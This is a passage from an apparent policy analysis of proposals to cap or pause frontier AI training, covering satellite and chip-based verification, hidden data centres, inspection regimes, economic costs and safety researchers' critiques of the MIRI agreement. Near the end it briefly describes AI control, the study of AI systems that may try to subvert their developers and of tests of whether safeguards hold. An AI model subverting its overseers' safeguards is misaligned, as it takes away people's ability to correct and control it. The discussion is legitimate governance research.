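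Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are "mostly detectable" down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They warn that the figure rests on a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. This shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

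The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a state were trying to, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call their treatment of concealment under-investigated and very uncertain.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) proposed combining satellite and infrared images with energy monitoring and customs records, and borrowed several of the techniques from nuclear non-proliferation. They thought detecting smaller violations would require more precise measurements of energy use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips to "hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because developers could spread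 a training run over many sites.

Tracking works well for chips not yet made, but for the millions already sold it depends on sales records and owners' honesty. In his talk, Scher hoped that most owners would obey a law requiring them to report their chips, since companies own most clusters and some of their employees would report a violation. He thought a foreign government would find it hard to check whether another state was enforcing such a law. He called the prospects good for large data centres and "sort of unclear" for smaller ones.

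### How the limit affects detection

If a state hid 10,000 H100s and ran them at half their theoretical speed, they would perform 5×10^18 FLOP/s and reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.3 days. They would take about 3.2 years to reach 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes and for the limit of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

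| Hidden H100s, at half speed | Visible to satellites if nobody conceals the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 7.6 months | 320 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 23 days | 32 years | 63 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 5.6 hours | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |

Breaking the 10^27 FLOP limit in *Keep the Future Human* within a year would take a site of more than 60,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide, so the proposal's lack of detection measures is less serious than it looks. But a violator could break the MIRI limit in eight months with chips that fit in a container. Violations of MIRI's rule that clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must move to monitored sites would be even harder to detect by satellite, since Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites begin to work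 well at about 600 times that size.

A low limit is thus much harder to verify than a high one, but missing a violation also does less harm. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips needs 3.2 years to match Grok 4 whether the treaty forbids runs above 10^24 or above 10^27 FLOP. MIRI set its limit well below the level it considers dangerous, so an undetected run of 2×10^24 FLOP would break the agreement without doing much harm. Inspectors mainly need to discover a hidden project before it produces something dangerous. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies a comparable test to nuclear material. Its inspectors aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities in time for others to act. AI has no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity.

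The available time would also shrink. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the hidden cluster could match Grok 4 with a run of about four months. Growth in hardware has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, each of which can monitor the other at a cost and might advance in secret. As the stock of compute grows during the pause, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other country has less time to respond. In the model, cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Gan's argument supports limiting chip production as well as training, and the MIRI agreement gives its Executive Council the power to limit chip production.

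### What inspectors could learn at declared sites

Declared sites are difficult to inspect because inspectors must learn enough to verify compliance without seeing confidential work. The same cluster may train a commercial model and process military intelligence on the same day, and neither the company nor its government wants a foreign inspector to see the details.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws on 18 interviews with experts to describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance. AI chips could record their own activity. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure power consumption and other physical signs of activity. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.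 In principle each of the six could verify an agreement alone, so a government that used several would not depend on any one of them.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, because they need little new technology. Their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the violator. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified with the hardware methods, but expected that a determined state could evade these methods until engineers made substantial progress. They also warned that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and recommended requiring several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through the chips.

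Their conclusions apply to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI limit. The survey is therefore much better evidence that a limit of 10^27 FLOP is feasible than that a limit of 10^24 is. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a developer stayed below a limit does not show that the limit was set at the right level, a caveat that applies to every draft.

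In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), a large group based at the University of Oxford, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Engineers would have to build special monitoring devices and install them in data centres. They would also have to create a data centre that both sides trusted, where inspectors could check computations without seeing the secrets involved.

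Five years is longer than the one or two that MIRI expected before an agreement took effect, although Scher co-wrote the report. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss. But if developers can do that, inspectors also have to find and monitor the small sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest task.

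Engineers have made some progress since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, describes how to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors. The record is raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still need a way to decide whether that activity was permitted.

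*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a technical assessment, names the Pause Button report among several international proposals that depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. The objection is fair to the Pause Button report, which relies on chips that stop after using up a licensed quota. It applies less to the MIRI agreement, which human inspectors and shutdowns could enforce from the start.

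Because the MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing models, inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre was only running models and not training them, a problem known as inference verification. Clymer reviewed the field in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* and judged that current prototypes would probably not slow training much. He left open whether governments could introduce better methods at short notice, and later added that he had become more hopeful and expected some prototypes within months.

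Clymer also guessed that a state might hide about 5% of its chips, since intelligence agencies have historically counted hidden weapons only to within about 15%. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China without naming an owner, and 5% of those would be 56,000. That is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out. If the hidden chips were as fast as H100s, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about seven months, even if declared sites were monitored perfectly.

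### Verifying a ban on research

In his 2025 talk, Scher described verifying MIRI's ban on research as one of the weak points in the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the agreement as its model, lists 28 possible measures, and leaves open exactly which research a treaty should forbid.

The main obstacle to verifying the ban on research is that researchers need little equipment. Barnett (2025) examined the improvements in method behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and MIRI's threshold for monitored sites is twice that. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. Much of the forbidden research could therefore be done on hardware that the agreement doesn't monitor.

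Scher gives several reasons why a ban might still work. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them at a scale that is easier to detect. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would avoid an illegal activity. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

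The agreement's list of approved methods would also reduce the value of secret research. Someone who found a better method on a small hidden cluster would risk getting caught if they used it for a large run at a monitored site. The list would not help against a state that also had a large hidden data centre.

AI systems that can do research themselves would make verification easier in one way and harder in others. People would object less to intensive surveillance of software than of scientists. But software is easy to copy and harder to find than a human researcher, and a secret project would need only chips and a capable model, without having to recruit experts who might talk. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge for the research ban. The training limit depends on that ban to stay meaningful, so failing to find hidden sites would eventually undermine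 both.

Scher trusts intelligence agencies and whistleblowers most to detect secret projects. He cites the American financial regulator as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known laboratories, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with human inspectors seeing the material only when something looks suspicious. The treaty body could also station auditors permanently in the laboratories, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

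Some of the 28 measures have poor records. Scher includes polygraph tests, although scientists have not shown that they screen staff reliably. He also suggests short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request such an inspection anywhere in another member state. The host is not allowed to refuse, but no member has made a request in the convention's almost thirty years. The right may still deter violations, but there is little evidence of what would happen if the United States demanded to inspect a Chinese military base.

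Scher, the agreement's first author, accepts that governments could misuse these powers to suppress dissent or legitimate science. He also writes that he remains "uncertain about how easy it will be for countries to verify restrictions" on research. A critic could reasonably ask why states should sign a ban when its designer is unsure how easily they could verify compliance.

### Inspectors instead of new technology

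In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argued that much of this discussion misses an easier solution. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and chip-use records, question employees and examine hardware, but could not change anything. AI companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, so governments would not have to wait for devices that protect secrets from a hostile state.

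Such inspectors could also enforce more precise rules than a compute cap. Choussat and Khoja suggest banning AI systems from doing AI research on their own and limiting the abilities that developers may add in post-training. These rules might hold up better than a FLOP limit as algorithms improve, because inspectors would see directly what a new method achieved.

Scher and Thiergart had already found in 2024 that most of the verification approaches they reviewed needed years of development, but that physical inspection could often be used instead. Choussat and Khoja go further and accept that the inspected companies would lose their secrets. They think the loss would be small, because employees change jobs, companies share their discoveries widely among staff, and foreign states can steal much of the rest.

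That is the weakest part of their case, because a spy obtains fragments and risks arrest, whereas an inspector would have lawful and continuous access to everything. The country with the better laboratories would also lose more, since it has more to reveal. Some laboratories also work for the armed forces, and their governments would be unlikely to let a rival read the files. If an inspector learned how to build a better model, inspection would spread knowledge that the MIRI agreement tries to contain.

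The proposal also makes no progress on finding hidden sites. Choussat and Khoja would compare chip producers' sales records with the chips at declared projects, and check satellite images and electricity use as an extra precaution. They expect this to give a confident count of the chips in existence, but Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that the comparison would miss perhaps a million of the chips already sold. If either country refused access, Choussat and Khoja would have the other rely on export controls, sabotage of suppliers and cyberattacks. These might slow a rival, but they would not show whether it was complying.

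Their reply does rebut the claim that a slowdown is impossible until engineers perfect new monitoring devices. The obstacle becomes whether the United States and China would admit each other's inspectors, which is a political question.

### The nuclear and chemical precedents

Writers on both sides of this debate appeal to arms control. Choussat and Khoja ask why inspectors who counted nuclear warheads in Siberia and North Dakota could not check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. Scher also cited the START treaties in his talk. Arms control specialists have discussed the comparison at length, but few have assessed a treaty draft by name. Baker, Harack, Wasil and their colleagues all wrote before the MIRI agreement appeared, and later work is mostly about AI verification in general.

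In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda, a specialist in nuclear weapons policy, and James McKeon, who also has experience in the field, complain that AI writers fail to distinguish between two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control treaties let rival states confirm that the other side is respecting limits on its weapons, and each treaty needs its own procedures. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required very intrusive inspections, while the nuclear test ban relies on a network of remote sensors.

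The distinction exposes a gap in the drafts. MIRI's technical body resembles the IAEA, but its most important members would be the United States and China, and each would want to check the other. The IAEA's compulsory inspections are a poor model for this because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not impose them on the recognised nuclear powers, which include both countries. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the same gap in their analysis, which does not cover how each country would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

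Some technologies are also easier to inspect than others. *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online defence policy magazine War on the Rocks, draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's work on missiles and biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to confuse with anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the site around it may contain valuable commercial secrets. AI data centres fall between the two. Their size and power consumption make them visible, but the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Counting warheads is therefore a better precedent for counting chips than for judging what the chips are doing.

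The article also explains why better monitoring may fail to produce agreement. Access that reassures one state can reveal weaknesses in the other, and records of chip use might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. Better analysis of those records detects more cheating but also extracts more secrets. The article therefore calls for monitoring systems that let the inspected state confirm what others collected and kept, though it describes their ability to withstand a hostile government as conjecture. It examines a hypothetical US-China agreement requiring states to declare large training runs, which is more modest than a cap.

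Other assessments rate AI as one of the harder things to verify, but not a hopeless case. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds significant similarities between the two fields, including the need to protect secrets and to keep national inventories of equipment that has peaceful uses. It also expects states to accept only less costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons while they give AI security a low priority, though this difference might shrink as the risks become more pressing. Harack and colleagues think that agreements to share AI knowledge or resources would be about as verifiable as older agreements on civilian nuclear energy. They regard rules on what computers may compute as a new kind of problem, because outsiders cannot observe a computation as they can a missile or a reactor. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and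 security, builds on their report and also rates AI as relatively hard to verify.

Scher concedes several of these differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most AI. The abilities that make an AI system valuable also make it dangerous. States do not yet fear AI as much as they fear nuclear and chemical weapons. He uses the precedents to show that countries have accepted comparable restrictions before, and does not claim that AI would be easy to control.

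Interest in verification has grown quickly. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's methods with the needs of AI governance one by one. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, from September 2026, argues that AI arms control will fail unless states can check each other's compliance. Panda and McKeon value the technical work, but observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI. They propose an exchange between experts on verification, so that the methods are ready if governments ever want them.

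The 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban ran into a political obstacle to verification. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Measurement could not settle the difference, because it depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators of a compute cap would similarly have to choose between accepting the possibility of an undiscovered data centre with 10,000 chips and excluding from the agreement whatever they could not check.

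## What a cap would cost, and the proposal to keep AI services running

Even a verifiable cap would have three economic costs. Companies would lose part of their investment in chips and data centres, the public would forgo any benefits of better models, and someone would have to pay for inspections for as long as the agreement lasted. There seem to be no published monetary estimates of any of these costs, but their size can be estimated roughly.

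### Three costs without a price

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a price of about $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted would have cost about $600 billion. The true figure could differ a good deal, because newer chips cost more and older ones have lost value, and the estimate leaves out buildings and power supplies. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, calls AI development a "multi-trillion-dollar investment" in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026).

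A cap would destroy only some of this value, because chips barred from training could still run existing models. The loss would be greatest under the 2023 treaty, whose wording covers models already on sale, and smallest under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which would at first affect only the largest new training runs.

Chipmakers' shares fell in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace its development of more powerful AI. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that on the next trading day Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%, but OpenAI had also just ruled out selling shares to the public that year. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected a pause in new models to cause no "material slowdown" in growth, since existing models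 would go on serving customers. These falls are weak evidence about the cost of a treaty, because investors were reacting to a voluntary proposal that might never be adopted, and none of the companies faced a ban on making or using its chips.

The lost benefits are harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the unbuilt models would have done. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that people have hardly begun to use the AI they have, and that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. If so, the early years of a pause would sacrifice relatively little, because businesses would still be learning to use what exists. The losses would grow as businesses ran out of new uses, and a pause lasting decades would eventually forgo most of what better AI could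 offer, including any medical advances that depended on it.

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that promotes innovation, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of "pacing" AI, or slowing its development, outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They favour measures that would have few downsides even if the feared risks never appeared, and that would not slow the spread of existing AI. If pacing became necessary, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading current AI faster. They were responding to a call by AI company employees for governments to pace development, not to any of the treaty drafts.

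Inspection would probably be the cheapest of the three. Choussat and Khoja give no price for their whole-lab inspections, and the monitoring cost in Gan's model is an abstract parameter, not a sum of money. As a rough guess, if governments posted 20 inspectors to each of the 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the highest estimate, at $250,000 a year per inspector, they would spend about $6.6 billion a year, around 1% of the purchase price of the world's AI chips. Companies might lose more through the exposure of their trade secrets than governments would spend on inspectors.

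### Why MIRI's drafters accept the cost

Scher and colleagues concede most of the economic objection. They expect the MIRI agreement to forgo benefits, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. They also say that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than they expect without it. They do not quantify any of these drawbacks. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so the lead they expect to give up is short.

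Scher and colleagues defend the cost by comparing it with the risk of human extinction. They write that many experts put that risk at around 10%, and argue that accepting even that chance would be inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers. Industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They agree that a ban is usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because they think humanity could not recover from losing control of it.

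The argument depends on the 10% risk estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 has much less reason to accept a large loss, particularly if better models might save many lives. The agreement must also reduce the danger and not just postpone it, so researchers would have to use the extra time to learn how to control superintelligence. For readers who doubt the danger, Scher and colleagues add that a halt would limit mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states.

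Their text would still allow the use of current AI and smaller training runs, but the supply of computing power for those uses is less secure. The Executive Council could limit chip production, and the treaty sketch published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. Its drafters think it would be "simple to stop the production of new AI chips" with little effect on phones and home computers, since factories could keep making chips for those devices under supervision. AI services would then depend on a fixed stock of chips that gradually failed, while demand for the services grew.

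### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", a plan to stop AI training while keeping AI services running. Krueger is one of the co-authors. Three others, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in a newspaper article. Mint published it in English, and the Spanish version is titled *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

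Under the plan, governments would first stop production of chips that can train frontier models. They could do this by controlling a few suppliers, as Koopmanschap and Barten had also judged. Even ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

Factories would then switch to "inference-only" chips. A chip designed for inference can omit or restrict the operations that training needs, and its makers could set it to run only models that had passed safety tests. Some designs build one model's weights into the circuits. These chips already exist, but few companies want them because they lose their value when a better model appears. A pause would remove this drawback, since an approved model would stay current for years. Krueger adds that thieves or smugglers who obtained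 inference-only chips could not use them to advance AI.

Until factories had made enough of the new chips, governments would have to find, register and monitor the old ones. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says the search would be easier because AI chips are expensive and businesses record them to claim tax deductions. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones, leaving fewer chips that a government could use to restart the race. The Mint article also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work.

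AI companies would keep their customers and could serve more of them each year. Their revenue is already large. The Los Angeles Times cited reports that Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Chip factories would also keep their orders. Krueger says the pause could happen without "tanking the U.S. economy".

A cap that kept AI services running would still cause losses. Owners would have to replace training chips, perhaps before they wore out, and investors who had put in money expecting much better models would not get them. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the developers of the approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. Customers would then pay part of the cost through higher prices.

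Governments could preserve AI services faster, without new chips. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, as a stopgap until better rules allowed training to resume. The chips could still train models, however, so a company could resume training as soon as the rule lapsed or inspectors lost access.

### Whether it could last ten years

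Eichengreen and colleagues think that a hardwired pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Holliday estimates about ten years, assuming that the United States and China both take part. Fithian argues that cheating would be hard because a country would have to hide a very large operation for months and pretend that the chips were doing something else. He estimates that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model at the time.

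How long the pause could last depends on how many chips escape the census. Krueger reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of the 20.2 million existing chips, which would leave about 20,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would escape, 50 times as many. If Astra's training took 100,000 chips five months, even 20,000 equally fast chips could repeat it in about 25 months. The table shows how that time would shrink if methods kept improving during the pause.

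| Yearly fall in compute needed for the same capability | Time for 20,000 hidden chips to match Astra after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (assumption) | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 times (assumption) | 3.3 months | 13 days |
| 2 times (assumption) | 24 days | 18 hours |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 3 days | 19 minutes |

Matching Astra alone would not break the pause, since Astra already exists. A model that needed ten times as much training would take ten times as long, but after ten years of progress at the threefold rate, the hidden chips could train even that model in about three hours. The decade is therefore plausible only if progress in methods slows sharply. Progress might slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but Barnett's findings suggest that many improvements need only a handful. Eichengreen and colleagues say that better algorithms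 would make cheating easier to hide, but their article does not propose a research ban like MIRI's.

There appears to be no detailed public critique of the working paper. A columnist at the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, in *The great threat from artificial intelligence*, discussed the general idea of halting AI through its chip suppliers and observed that ASML has competitors that could surpass it. Fithian thinks China has come closest to a supply chain of its own, but can build only the second-best type of printing machine and still needs foreign parts. The drafters at If Anyone Builds It estimate that copying the whole chain would probably take an advanced country more than ten years. That would cover the planned pause, but not much more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions the further threat of a new way to make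 AI chips without today's enormous factories, which it calls speculative.

Earlier work also raises doubts about separating training from inference. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered restricting chips to approved models, and thought the main difficulty would be making the restriction secure. Building a model's weights into the circuits avoids much of that problem, because there is no setting for an owner to unlock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that developers can use inference compute to improve a model's performance for customers, or as part of a training programme inside the laboratory. Inference-only chips could therefore let an approved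 model perform better by reasoning for longer. They could also produce large amounts of text for training another model on hidden chips, although those chips would have to be capable of training.

### What happens when a pause ends

Critics of pauses also worry about an "overhang". Companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding better methods while large training runs are banned. When the pause ends, developers could make several years' progress in one step. If the world's compute doubled and methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years developers could start a run with 36 times the effective compute of the last one. Without a pause, they would have built intermediate models, and researchers could have learned from the faults in each.

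The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, has warned that unused compute could make progress very fast once an international agreement ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause could backfire. A reader of the blog AI Impacts argued that most technologies would not build up an overhang, because research into the technology itself limits them. The reader suggested that AI may be different, since compute may be the limit and will keep getting cheaper whether or not governments pause frontier AI.

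There is little direct evidence on either side. Pauses so far have been short, such as the few weeks OpenAI held back its biggest training run in 2026, so the argument relies on mathematical models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) suggests that a pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything during it and compute keeps growing. In its model, an AI system adds risk for every month it exists, and each advance to a more capable system adds more. A twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total risk, because the first system is fairly safe, and later reduces it by 0.201, because developers have more compute after the pause and spend less time with the dangerous systems that follow.

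A pause that begins 12.8 months into the model's period of rapid progress neither raises nor lowers risk, and a later one raises it, because developers would be waiting with a more dangerous system. The result also depends on an untested assumption that the risk of each advance grows only in proportion to the speed of progress. If it grows faster than that, the jump after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented, which is what critics of an overhang fear.

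The hardwired pause would remove much of the overhang in chips, because the stock of chips that can train AI models would shrink each year. The MIRI agreement's controls on chip production and research could have a similar effect. If a pause ended by agreement, governments could spread out the jump by raising the training limit gradually, but they could not do this if it ended because one side cheated or withdrew. Under the hardwired pause, chip factories would also still be running, and might return to making training-capable chips much faster than a country could build new factories.

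## The MIRI agreement and its critics among safety researchers

Much of the detailed criticism of the MIRI agreement came from people who share its authors' fear of superintelligence. Most of them wrote on the internet forum where Scher and colleagues announced the agreement on 18 November 2025. Some objected to the wording of particular articles. Others thought a long halt was the wrong strategy because it would slow safety research and might collapse.

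### From a world agency to a pact between two countries

The agreement grew out of several earlier versions. In May 2025 the same team at MIRI compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and judged that only one avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that one, humanity would develop the means to monitor and restrict AI development, an "off switch", and would then probably use it to halt development. In his August talk, Scher proposed a treaty with an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans.

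Under the September draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all parties would join an International Superintelligence Agency and have one vote each in its conference. Five of the 15 seats on its Executive Council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries. The Council would decide most questions by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block those decisions alone. The drafters wrote that they were not policymakers or well versed in international law.

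One of the drafters later told a reader what had changed in the November version. The team had dropped the central agency. Instead, a technical body would help states coordinate, while the main members, starting with the United States and China, would do most of the verification through their own intelligence services. The team now called the text an agreement instead of a treaty, which the drafter described as a mostly rhetorical change. It had also added a list of permitted research and several appendices, including one on reaching the agreement in stages.

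The November version gives the United States and China much more power. Under the September draft, a developer who reported a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start it if the agency had not responded within 30 days, although it could extend its review. According to MIRI's 2026 summary, such a run would now need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An inspector from either country could therefore stop a university's run in the other.

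The stages also reversed the drafters' earlier advice. In September they recommended against taking smaller steps first because they thought the situation was already out of hand, although the team was working on proposals of that kind. In the November paper, Scher and colleagues accept that such steps would let governments act before they had the political will for a halt. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking AI hardware domestically. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would conclude the full agreement, which other countries could join, only after negotiating verifiable limits and testing verification together.

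In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### How long the halt would last

Advocates of Plan A, which would slow AI development under government control without stopping it, raised most of the objections about strategy. The most detailed came from a participant who wrote as one of the plan's planners. This was probably Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A, since another participant mentioned a "Thomas" on that side of the debate. Scher and colleagues had thanked Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, for comments on earlier versions of the agreement.

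The Plan A advocate complained that the paper blurs two claims, that the world needs to halt for decades and that it might need to. He accepted only the second. Scher and colleagues do shift between the two, writing in their introduction that the halt would last "potentially decades" but later listing "halting for decades" among the parts of the plan they consider necessary.

Scher and colleagues' reasoning supports only the weaker claim, that governments may need a long halt. They argue that nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence (to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), so governments should prepare for a long halt in case they need one. They agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. In the announcement, they wrote that the halt "could mean decades". The agreement sets no length for the halt,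 so they could answer this objection by rewriting a few sentences of the commentary.

Ending the halt under the MIRI agreement would require consensus on the Executive Council, as would any other fundamental change. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in force by refusing to lift them. The other country could then withdraw with a year's notice, but the agreement would probably collapse. People who expect researchers to solve alignment within ten years have reason to prefer limits that expire unless both countries renew them, while those who expect it to take 40 years would keep the current rule.

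The two sides might narrow their disagreement if they could estimate how much each extra year would help. The Plan A advocate said his group was trying to survey researchers it respected on this question. He already believed that going from no extra time to years or decades would improve the odds considerably.

### Whether the research ban would slow alignment

The same critic called it a mistake to ban AI research, because the ban would also slow research on alignment. Besides time, he argued, alignment researchers benefit from money, talent, computing power and more capable AI systems, which can serve as assistants and as subjects for experiments. He wanted researchers to work with the most capable models they could study at minimal risk, and asked MIRI how it weighed extra time alone against extra time with better models.

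He relied partly on AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their developers. Control evaluations test whether the safeguards would hold if a model tried to subvert them. He thought people could plausibly control AI systems moderately more capable than humans, particularly if those systems were superhuman only in some fields. He was not confident of this and did not claim that control would be sufficient. If it failed, Plan A would switch to another approach, such as making humans more intelligent.

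Scher and colleagues also respond to the related proposal that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this and later disbanded it, and a team at Anthropic is still working on it. The MIRI drafters doubt that it would succeed, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be aligned themselves, or safe to use despite being misaligned, and the drafters think both are unlikely. They accept that the plan might work with far more caution than the industry shows today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

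Part of this dispute is about how generous the exemptions would be. Another participant imagined a team of government safety researchers whose experiments needed more computing power than the agreement allowed. The team could petition the international body, which would ask independent researchers to confirm the need and, if they did, arrange for a data centre. On this reading, such permission is the main purpose of Plan A but an exception in the MIRI agreement. The agreement's text partly supports this reading, since it allows the technical body to authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes. If the body granted many exemptions, alignment researchers would lose much less than the critic feared.

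However, safety research can also make AI systems more powerful. In a related discussion of the book's treaty, a commenter gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed the method, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. The commenter concluded that simply giving more money and compute to anyone who called their work safety research would not make AI safer. A safety exemption would need reviewers able to refuse most of the projects that applied for it.

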